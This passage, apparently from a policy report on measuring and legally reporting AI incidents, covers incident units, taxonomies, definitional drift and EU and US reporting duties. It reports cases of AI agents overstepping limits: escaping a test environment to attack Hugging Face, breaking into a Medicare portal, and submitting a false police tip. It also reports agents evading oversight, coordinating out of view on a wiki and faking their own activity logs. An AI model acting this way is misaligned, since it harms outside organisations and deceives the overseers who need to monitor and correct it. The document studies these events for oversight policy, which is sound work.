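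Mengesha and colleagues show how much the unit can matter. They searched two databases for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to do the matching, and for the OECD's monitor, AIM, they also removed duplicates and general articles by hand.

| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
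|---|---|---|---|
| AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Harms estimated from those AIID records | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 |
| AIM entries | 8 | 77 | About 10 |
| Separate cases behind the AIM entries | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Almost all of the 10,014 or more harms come from two AIID records. One concerns OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, which does not establish how the chatbot answered them. The other is an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. Three more of the 12 records describe safety tests, in which nobody was in danger. The smaller figures are not much better evidence of a trend, because the researchers' software is supposed to abstain when either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two.

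The compiler should store two numbers with each record, one for the event and one for the people harmed, with a range if the second is uncertain. The compiler should also publish the rule for merging records. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates out of 602 candidates, leaving 487, and published every merge decision so that anyone who prefers a different unit can recount.

Software can help find duplicates. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM's software finds the ten existing entries most similar to a new one, then uses a language model to check whether any of them belongs with it. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a similar search for the AIID's editors. Neither tool can provide the rule for whether 10,000 overdoses should count as one incident.

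Some harms have no natural unit to count. Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommendation system, which allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say that any single viewing harmed anybody, even if the overall effect on politics was bad. The AIID has one record for it, which is useful to someone looking for examples but gives almost no information about how much harm occurred.

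### Sorting incidents by cause or by harm

A taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting incidents, much as Farr sorted causes of death. Most AI taxonomies sort incidents either by cause or by the harm that resulted. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers causes. For the insulin case, a coder would record the system's goal, the kind of model and the technical failure, and mark each entry as known or potential. CSET's taxonomy covers harm, so the same case would go under injury to health. CSET also separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, which people usually can't observe directly. The MIT AI Risk Repository has one taxonomy of each kind.

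Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can coexist because they are used to answer different questions, but that conflicting definitions cause trouble because legal duties depend on them. This seems right, provided the reader of a chart knows which taxonomy it uses and how many incidents it covers. When Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024, the AIID had more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET classifications and 188 had GMF ones. GMF also suits only part of the collection. In a voice-cloning scam, for example, the software usually works as its makers intended, so there is no technical failure to classify.

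Careful coders disagree for several reasons. Sources often leave out facts that coders need, such as which model a company used. To decide whether AI caused a harm, coders must judge what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. For intangible harm, they must also decide whether it happened at all, and Paeth and colleagues found that coders' cultural and personal backgrounds affect that judgment. Better instructions and examples reduced the disagreement but did not remove it.

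Measuring agreement requires coders to work separately. CSET has two people classify each incident independently, then adds peer review and random checks, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. In the agent registry, a second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels. Kumar and colleagues therefore rightly give no agreement figure, since people tend to accept an answer they can already see.

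Language models now do much of this work, but there is little evidence on how accurate they are. Mengesha and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with human coders on two questions, using Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as the measure in MIT's pilot test. On whether an incident fully matched the question about injuries and damage involving driverless cars, average agreement was 0.69 between the model and the humans and 0.56 among the humans. For the chatbot question, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. The model did worse on one part of the driverless-car question, whether the specified harm had occurred, where its agreement with the humans was 0.51, compared with 0.80 among the humans.

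These results are encouraging, but they rest on three human coders for one question, four for the other, and a single run of one model. One human agreed perfectly with the model on chatbots, and the researchers suspect that the labels may have leaked. Claude 3.5 Haiku is well behind current models, so a repeat with a newer model would probably go better. But agreement with humans doesn't guarantee accuracy, because if a newspaper wrongly blames an AI system for an accident, a model and a human may both believe it.

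### What to specify before counting

The SORT framework of Mengesha and colleagues asks an analyst to settle four things in advance:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk.
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm.
- **Risk event:** the harm to count.
- **Timeframe:** the period of observation.

For the insulin case, the question might be how many hospital patients in England received more than twice the correct insulin dose in each calendar year, among those whose dose an AI system suggested. The word "received" excludes near misses, and "AI system" excludes the spreadsheet. The question also determines the unit. This one counts patients, so the fault adds 10,000 to the total, but it would add only one if the question were how many dosing systems gave at least one patient an overdose.

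An analyst's question can be too narrow. For example, a search for suicides among teenagers who used chatbots may find few full matches and many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or attempted suicides. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a hint to widen the question.

SORT does not set a standard of evidence, so the analyst still has to decide whether a lawsuit's allegation is enough to count an incident. It also can't make a vague event precise, so two people could read the same conversation and disagree about whether a chatbot "failed to discourage" self-harm. Analysts should record how they decide such cases as they come up, and publish those decisions with the figure.

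### Three ways a definition drifts

Definitional drift is a change over time in what a count includes. A new rule is the easiest kind to notice because it usually has a date. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as "adaptive", and its rules grow as editors meet new cases. This is reasonable for an archive meant to help people learn from failures, but it means that editors judged the incidents of 2021 and 2026 by somewhat different rules. AIAAIC's definition also appears in more than one form. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes a version that does not mention harm, while the version in Sidhu and colleagues requires actual or potential harm. Anyone who downloads a database should also save its definition.

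Changing the classifier in effect changes the rule for what counts as an incident. The OECD says it replaced AIM's older machine-learning methods with language models in November 2024 and is now reclassifying earlier records the same way. Until that work is complete, a chart that spans November 2024 mixes two methods. Later model changes could have a similar, if smaller, effect.

The habits of journalists and editors can change while the written rule stays the same. A journalist who blamed "a computer error" in 2018 might blame "AI" for the same fault today. An editor who has read hundreds of deepfake scams may start to reject minor ones. Journalists' habits affect AIM particularly directly because its software classifies individual articles as well as the event. If two of three articles about an incident read more like warnings, the software classifies the event as a hazard.

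Editors can check whether their standard for accepting incidents has changed by recoding old submissions, including rejected ones, without seeing the earlier decisions. If their predecessors accepted 50 out of 100 and they accept 60, the standard has loosened by about a fifth. Repeating the test every year with the same 100 submissions would show gradual changes, although editors may begin to remember the cases. The test can't detect a change in what journalists choose to report, because the submissions don't include stories that journalists didn't write.

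Changing technology causes a third kind of drift. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of technical methods written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Adding new categories would solve that problem, but the counts would no longer be comparable with those from earlier years.

The larger problem is the spread of AI into ordinary software. Suppose an airline's booking system fails because of a bug in code that an AI assistant wrote. To apply the AIID's test, an editor would have to know whether a human programmer would have made the same mistake, which nobody can find out. Once AI has a part in most software, a large share of software failures will raise this question, and a count of "AI incidents" will be about as informative as a count of "computer incidents" would be now.

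On deliberate misuse, McGregor warns that "we are approaching an infinity" and advises people to be specific about the type of incident. This is good advice for anyone starting a statistic today, because a specific category such as overdoses involving dosing software will still be meaningful in ten years, even if nobody calls the software AI by then.

### The AIDS definition of 1993

The CDC's January 1993 change to its definition of an AIDS case is a well-measured US example of a changed counting rule. Until then, an adult with HIV counted as a case only after developing one of a list of illnesses, such as *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. The new definition also counted any adult or adolescent with HIV whose blood had fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microlitre. The virus destroys these immune cells, and healthy people usually have at least 500. The CDC also added tuberculosis of the lungs, recurrent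 pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer to the list.

Health departments reported about 49,000 adult and adolescent cases in 1992 and 103,500 in 1993, an increase of 111 per cent. Because they also reported the grounds for each diagnosis, the CDC could tell that about 55,400 of the 1993 cases qualified only through the new criteria. About 48,100 met the old criteria, slightly fewer than in 1992. Without the grounds for diagnosis, the epidemic would have seemed to double suddenly.

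The new definition was arguably better because it counted seriously ill people whom the old one had missed. Reports rose proportionally more among women than among men. The CDC could improve its definition and still track the trend because it knew which cases met the old one.

### Linking an old series to a new one

An AI incident database can keep its counts comparable after a rule change by coding one year's events under both the old and new rules. Suppose the old rule yields 100 incidents for 2025 and the new rule yields 160. The analyst then multiplies earlier totals by 160 / 100 = 1.6 to make them comparable with counts under the new rule.

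| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 80 | 100 | – |
| New rule | – | 160 | 200 |
| Linked series, new basis | 128 | 160 | 200 |

The linked series shows incidents growing by 25 per cent each year. Without the link, someone might compare the 100 incidents of 2025 with the 200 of 2026 and conclude that incidents had doubled.

The ratio is an estimate. If all 100 old-rule incidents are among the 160, and 2025 was a typical year, the 95 per cent range for the ratio is roughly 1.4 to 1.8. The analyst should also publish how many incidents met both rules, how many met only the old one, and how many met only the new one, because a ratio of 1.6 could also come from a rule that dropped 40 incidents and added 100. That would be a much bigger change in what the database covers.

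Linking fails when the mix of incidents changes. Suppose the new rule doubles the 2025 count of chatbot incidents from 60 to 120 but leaves the count of deepfakes at 40. If the 80 incidents counted in 2024 were 72 deepfakes and 8 chatbot incidents, the new rule would have given 72 + 16 = 88. The linked figure, 80 × 160/100 = 128, is 45 per cent too high. A separate ratio for each type solves this if each type has enough incidents, but no ratio can be calculated for a type that the old rule excluded altogether.

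The first year under a new rule may also be unusual. In 1993, many of the new AIDS cases were people whose CD4 count had been low for some time, and doctors reported them all at once. The total fell to about 80,000 in 1994, partly because this backlog had cleared. The old-rule count also became less reliable, because someone already reported for a low CD4 count might not be reported again after developing a listed illness. An AI database that begins to accept near misses will probably receive a similar backlog. The announcement itself may also prompt people to submit more reports, and coding the same submissions twice cannot measure that effect.

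The CDC tried to continue the old series by estimating when each person with a low CD4 count would have developed a listed illness. This worked for a few years, until new drug combinations began keeping many of these people well from about 1996 and the CDC could no longer estimate the timing reliably. Estimates linking counts under two definitions of an AI incident could become unreliable in the same way if, for instance, better safeguards stopped most near misses from turning into harm.

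Double coding under a wider definition also requires records of the events that the old definition excluded. An archive that has kept only accepted incidents can apply a narrower definition to its past, but not a wider one. By 2022 the AIID had excluded events in its review queue, where McGregor and colleagues describe a backlog of rejected "issues", meaning risks that had not yet led to a known harm. Where the old material is gone, an archive should mark a break in the chart and make no claim about the trend across it.

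## Choosing what must be reported by law

The AIID's editors apply their case definition to reports that people choose to send them. When a legislature writes a case definition into law, it decides what companies have to disclose, and the government may never hear of events that fall outside the definition. The legislature also has to decide who reports, to whom, how fast and on what form, and how much the public will see.

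In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. The attack compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but the agents took no customer data. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), the AIM entry for the breach, classifies it as an incident because a malfunction during testing led directly to a cyberattack.

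California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives AI incident reports under state law, disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told legislators on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI did report it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. Official counts for 2026 could therefore include the breach in the EU but not in California.

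### The duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen applicants or banks use to judge credit. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover roughly the same companies, which they call frontier developers. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

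| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A national authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, probably December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
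| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A state office | 72 hours | January 2027 |

SB 53 also gives developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the developer can send that warning to an authority appropriate to the case, such as the police. The developer doesn't have to send it to the Office of Emergency Services, so a statistic has to be based on the 15-day reports.

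These duties all fall on the developer, with no second reporter like the head of the household in the British Act of 1889. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. None of the four duties in the table required Hugging Face, as the victim, to report anything. California lets members of the public use its reporting channel, but the office must review developers' reports, while reviewing the public's reports is optional.

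Relying on the developer to report an incident works badly when the developer doesn't notice it. For two months, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki and passed messages to each other in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught it.

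### Whether California's law covered the breach

Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which is any one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the scale of such a risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
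- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The breach injured nobody and cost far less than a billion dollars, which rules out every category except the one about deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find every part of that category arguable. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't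 help OpenAI, because its test measured hacking skill on set tasks and was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to satisfy, because a break-in with limited damage is much less severe than fifty deaths.

Some of the evidence arrived after Snow had testified. In late August the research nonprofit METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that they were deceptive. The new facts are less decisive on catastrophic risk, although hundreds of agents jointly attacking an outside company without instructions must be close to the clearest warning possible without casualties. The office's reading of the law is defensible, but two competent lawyers could disagree about it, so a count of such judgments will partly reflect who made them.

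Arnold and Llerena also object that the law requires a report only after the developer has established that an event involved deception and increased the risk of catastrophe. Officials would need the report to find that out. At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition word for word. This makes the three states' records comparable but also means one event may produce three reports, so anyone adding up the totals has to match reports of the same event first.

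Federal rules could also change California's count. SB 53 lets the office accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own requirements, provided the federal reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent and are meant to address catastrophic risk. The federal document does not have to require any report to California. If the office designated a new federal law or a White House reporting process, developers who followed it could stop filing with the state, and California's total might fall to zero without any change in safety.

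### Whether the EU's law covered it

Two things are in dispute here, namely whether the Act applied to the models and whether the breach was serious enough.

The Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. According to OpenAI, the model chiefly responsible for the breach was an internal research model it had never released. On a strict reading, OpenAI did not have to report that model's behaviour. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* replies that another of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe.

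The Act might also apply to unreleased models. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that has broken into another company is arguably being tested in those conditions, even if its developer did not intend that. The Commission told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies legal certainty.

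The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A break-in at a technology company fits none of these neatly. The closest is probably harm to property, if damage to computer systems counts. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the Act, cannot enlarge the Act's definition, but it gives some support to a wider reading because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. It replaces "without undue delay" with fixed limits of five days for those breaches, two for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for the remaining harms.

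Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future breaches may not be. This seems right, largely because a released model took part. If all the agents had run on unreleased models, the case for a duty to report would have depended on the Commission's tentative view of internal use.

In the EU, the AI Office sought more information after the report. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organisations, both gave it documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. Since 2 August it has also been able to demand access to models and to fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. SB 53's reporting section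 requires California's office to review reports but gives it no comparable power to ask for more information. Arnold and Llerena want the states to add such a power.

### When Article 73 starts, and what it will miss

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

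The reporting duty in Article 73 is arguably already in force, because the article is not in the same chapter of the Act as the main requirements for high-risk systems, and provisions that the Omnibus left alone have applied since August 2026. This probably has little practical effect, because the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk. The first full calendar year of reports is therefore likely to be 2028.

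Even then, the Article 73 total will leave out a good deal of harm from high-risk systems. Where another EU law already requires reports about a product, as with medical devices, the company reports harm to health under that law (Taylor Wessing, 2025) and uses the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights. If the faulty insulin software from the earlier example gave 10,000 patients an overdose, the medical device regulators would receive the reports and the Article 73 count would not change. This rule spares the manufacturer from reporting twice, but a statistician counting serious AI incidents in Europe would have to collect records from several regulators, and the medical device form would need a box to mark that the device used AI.

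### What the forms ask for

California's form has four fields. The Commission's template for general-purpose models follows the code of practice and covers much more. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the template to 4 November 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items. The table compares them with what someone compiling a statistic would need.

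| Information | California SB 53 | Commission template for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Date | Start and end dates |
| Which legal criterion it met | Yes | Not a separate item |
| Harm and who suffered it | Only in the short description | Yes, but no required count of people |
| Model involved | Only in the short description | Yes |
| Internal use or public release | Whether it involved internal use | Not a separate item |
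| Causes | Only in the short description | Chain of events and root cause |
| Near misses | No | Connected patterns, which may include near misses |
| Exposure | No | No |

California asks for the reasons an incident qualifies, which is useful because the state may later add categories. Analysts could then separate reports that qualify only under the new categories from the rest, as the CDC did with AIDS cases in 1993.

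The European template is far better for finding out why something went wrong, but it makes incidents harder to count because each one generates several documents. The company files an initial report, an update every four weeks until it resolves the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident that took ten weeks to resolve would produce four documents. The template also has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, as act legal points out. Companies may also group similar incidents into one report. The AI Office therefore needs to give each incident its own number and record how many events a grouped report contains.

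The Commission's separate draft template for high-risk systems has five sections, and Taylor Wessing expects it to give authorities across the EU consistent and comparable data. The Commission also wants the template to fit with the OECD's common reporting framework, a set of 29 mostly optional criteria for describing an incident. The framework is meant for incidents of every kind in any country, so it covers the industry, the people affected and the type of system in more detail than the two legal forms do. CSET proposes similar components for a mandatory regime: the type of event, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. It would also have companies report near misses.

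All of these designs describe events well, but they collect little of the data needed for a denominator. The closest substitute is a category in the OECD's separate framework for classifying AI systems, which records whether a deployment is a pilot, narrow, broad or widespread, but these labels are too vague to calculate a rate from. Suppose a company reports three serious harms involving its chatbot this year and six next year. If the number of conversations stayed at one billion, the rate doubled, but if it rose to four billion, the rate halved. The company knows which happened, but the authority's form has no field for the number of conversations.

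Exposure needs its own regular return, perhaps quarterly. Companies fill in the incident form only when something goes wrong, so if exposure were just a field on that form, the authority would have no figures for quiet periods or for companies with no incidents, and any rate it calculated would be too high. The return should use a unit that suits the harm, which could be conversations for chatbots and hours of operation for agents, and list internal testing separately. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, for which no public measure of exposure exists.

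A regular return also lets a company state that it had nothing to report. Without one, an authority can't tell whether a company that sent nothing had no incidents or failed to report them. The Parish Clerks' Company expected regular returns, so it could at least see when a clerk's was missing.

Both legal forms also lack fields for the number of people harmed, with a range if it is uncertain, and the date the incident was discovered. Analysts could compare the discovery date with the incident date to estimate how many recent incidents have not yet been discovered.

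### What the public will see

Incident reports to California's office are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information for the legislature and the governor. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The yearly report will cover incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous report. If a developer files in November and the office finishes its review in February, the incident will appear a year late. The total will therefore partly measure how quickly the staff work, much as the number of new AIID records does. The office could avoid this by publishing how many reports it received, how many it reviewed and the years when the incidents happened. It should also publish a zero if it received no reports, since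 a zero in the year of the Hugging Face breach would help readers judge the threshold.

Reports are hard to anonymize when there are so few. If California received one report in a year when a single company had been in the news, readers would know whose it was. Officials might then publish little more than the count.

The European arrangements are no more open so far. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the German wiki. Later in September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but neither the wiki nor a May episode in which, according to security researchers, its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems. Hennis (2026) adds in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Commission had not disclosed when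 the wiki report arrived or which article OpenAI had filed it under. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one report or two on the three episodes. A public register listing each report's number, date and legal category would settle this without revealing anything sensitive about the models.

The official counts may also overlap with the public ones. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign the code of practice commit to looking for serious incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases. If a company finds a case in the AIID and reports it to the AI Office, the two records are not independent evidence that such cases are common.

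### How many reports to expect

A change in a small count means little, because it could easily be due to chance. Suppose reportable events occur at random, at a steady average of two a year. By chance alone, about one year in seven will have none, and about one in seven will have four or more. An authority using the usual statistical test needs about 23 reports in the first year to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true doubling the next year, and about 280 to have the same chance of detecting an increase of a quarter.

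SB 53 will almost certainly produce fewer than 23 reports. Mission Local lists break-ins in 2026 by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the occupation of the German wiki, and finds that the law covered none of them. Since the rest of the definition requires an injury, a death or a catastrophe, a reasonable guess is zero to three reports a year from all developers combined. New York and Illinois will mostly receive reports of the same events. A sudden increase to ten would deserve immediate attention, but the numbers will be too small to support a trend line.

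MLex reports that the AI Office has sent information requests to more than 30 companies, which gives a rough idea of how many Article 55 covers. OpenAI seems to have filed one or two reports in 2026. At that rate, five leading companies would file 5 to 10 a year, and 30 companies would file 30 to 60. The higher range would be enough to detect a doubling, but it is optimistic because most of those companies have far fewer users and agents than OpenAI.

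The total could be much larger if companies read "serious harm to health" broadly. ChatGPT had 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025. If one in a million of them were seriously harmed over a year in a way that plausibly involved the chatbot, there would be 850 cases worldwide from this product alone. Whether OpenAI had to report each one would depend on what "indirectly leads to" means for a suicide or a psychotic episode with several causes. The same wording could produce ten reports a year or a thousand, and new legal advice at one company could change the total more than any change in the safety of its models.

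Reports under Article 73 have the best prospects of becoming a useful statistic. If we assume that each of the 27 member states receives ten a year, the total is 270, nearly enough to detect a 25% increase. An even split among the Act's eight areas of stand-alone high-risk use, from biometrics to the courts, gives about 34 reports per area, enough to detect only a doubling. Early totals will depend heavily on which countries have an authority that companies know about and take seriously.

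Reporting duties may still be worthwhile at these numbers. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as the first purpose of reporting. An official can act on a single well-described report, as a medical officer could act on one certificate with an address.

### Where to set the threshold

The simplest way to get more reports is to lower the threshold for reporting. Arnold and Llerena argue that a law requiring reports only of mass harm gives the government little information it would not get from the news. They would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They would also include events that are unexpected, reveal advanced AI abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach would meet almost all of these criteria.

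A change has some political support. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's leaders have called for a stronger SB 53 since the breach. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach had Governor Newsom not vetoed it in 2024. This is plausible but not certain, because SB 1047 made a model acting autonomously reportable only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Lawyers would have argued about that condition much as they now argue about SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) likewise concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

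One argument against a low threshold is the work it would create. If developers had 1,000 lesser events a year to report, short forms taking two hours each would require 2,000 hours, a little more than one person's working year. Root-cause analyses taking 100 hours each would require 100,000 hours, or nearly 60 people working for a year, and these would probably be the people best able to fix the problems. Officials would also have to read every report, and one like the Hugging Face report could sit unread among hundreds about agents that opened the wrong web page.

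A low threshold can also make the count harder to interpret. "Unexpected" behaviour is common in AI research, and a company that looks harder finds more of it. If one developer with thorough monitoring filed 400 reports and a careless rival filed 20, the published totals would make the first look twenty times worse. A high threshold reduces this problem, since a death is harder to overlook than an odd line in an activity log.

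A two-tier system is probably best. Developers would report serious events individually and quickly, and explain the causes later. For less serious events, they would send only quarterly counts in fixed categories, along with exposure data. Arnold and Llerena favour a similar approach for less urgent events, in which companies could aggregate and anonymise periodic reports. The EU already has part of this system. Hennis points out that the AI Act doesn't mention near misses, but the code of practice requires companies to consider them when reviewing their safety frameworks. However, the AI Office receives near-miss data mainly as an attachment to a serious incident report, so a company with fifty near misses and no serious incident may send it nothing.

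The trigger for the upper tier should be a fact that a company can establish within days. One possible trigger is an AI agent gaining access to someone else's computer system without the owner's permission. This would cover the Hugging Face breach regardless of whether the agents were deceptive, whether OpenAI had released the model, or how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is. It would miss dangerous behaviour that stayed inside the company, so the legislature would need a second trigger for that, such as an agent disabling its developer's monitoring.

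An amendment like this would break the continuity of California's statistics almost as soon as they began, so the office should keep marking which reports would have qualified under the original four categories.

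## Getting incidents reported

A legal duty to report incidents produces reports only of events that a company has noticed and is willing to describe. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form suggesting that it might know something about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site's records listed the tip as spam, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The tip injured nobody, so California's law would almost certainly not have required a report. If Anthropic had not told the police, the tip would have stayed marked as spam.

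### Why incidents stay out of the record

Incidents probably go unreported most often because nobody notices them. AI companies run their agents so often that no person could read all the logs, and they find many incidents only when they review past runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" when it discovered that one of its agents had broken into an Australian health portal. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 items for its July announcement that its models had got into outside systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). By late September, the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*, which cites Axios. It is unclear how many of these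 would count as incidents under any definition in use.

When anyone can download a model's weights, even the developer cannot see how people use it. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) therefore want reporting to cover the whole chain of businesses that put a model to use.

Victims usually know less about an incident than the AI company does. The Australian agency and the Philadelphia police both keep records and employ people to check them, yet both learned what had happened from the AI company. A job applicant rejected by a model has no log to check and, like Kimberlee Williams after her arrest, may have no reason to suspect that software was involved.

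A company can also keep an incident quiet by paying the victim a confidential settlement before they sue, which leaves no court file for a journalist to find. Once a lawsuit begins, the complaint is usually public, so the AIID's editors could record the suicide of a teenager who had used Character.AI, a chatbot service, well before the company settled with the family. Nobody seems to know how many AI cases are settled before a lawsuit is filed.

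Some people who know about an incident have nothing to fear from reporting it, but don't bother. Someone who reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID) gets no refund, repair or explanation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, reports that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society. The companies and agencies that hold the details contribute little.

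Legal duties to report incidents have not yet changed much about how the public learns of them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, finds that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had broken into and AI firms' own announcements.

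### How late the 2026 disclosures came

Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government health institute, it hacked into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

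OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, after another 29 days. The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found it the following afternoon. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for the delay, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

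The Philadelphia police learned of the false murder tip 81 days after it was sent. They criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). But *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that Anthropic detected the tip only in late September. Anthropic therefore did not know about the tip for about ten weeks, and then took another one or two to notify the police. Hoefer also describes 20 incomplete visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted to a live State Department website in May and August, after a practice form had failed to load. The public learned of the first of these at least four months after it was submitted.

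Most of the delay in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases came before the company knew about the incidents. A legal limit of 15 days from discovery would have required OpenAI to email Australia by 27 August, only two weeks earlier than it did, and might have made no difference in Philadelphia. Companies would have to check their logs sooner to shorten the rest of the delay. OpenAI's wish to investigate before reporting is easier to deal with, because a law can require a two-line notice immediately and the analysis later.

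### Whether fear of lawsuits explains the silence

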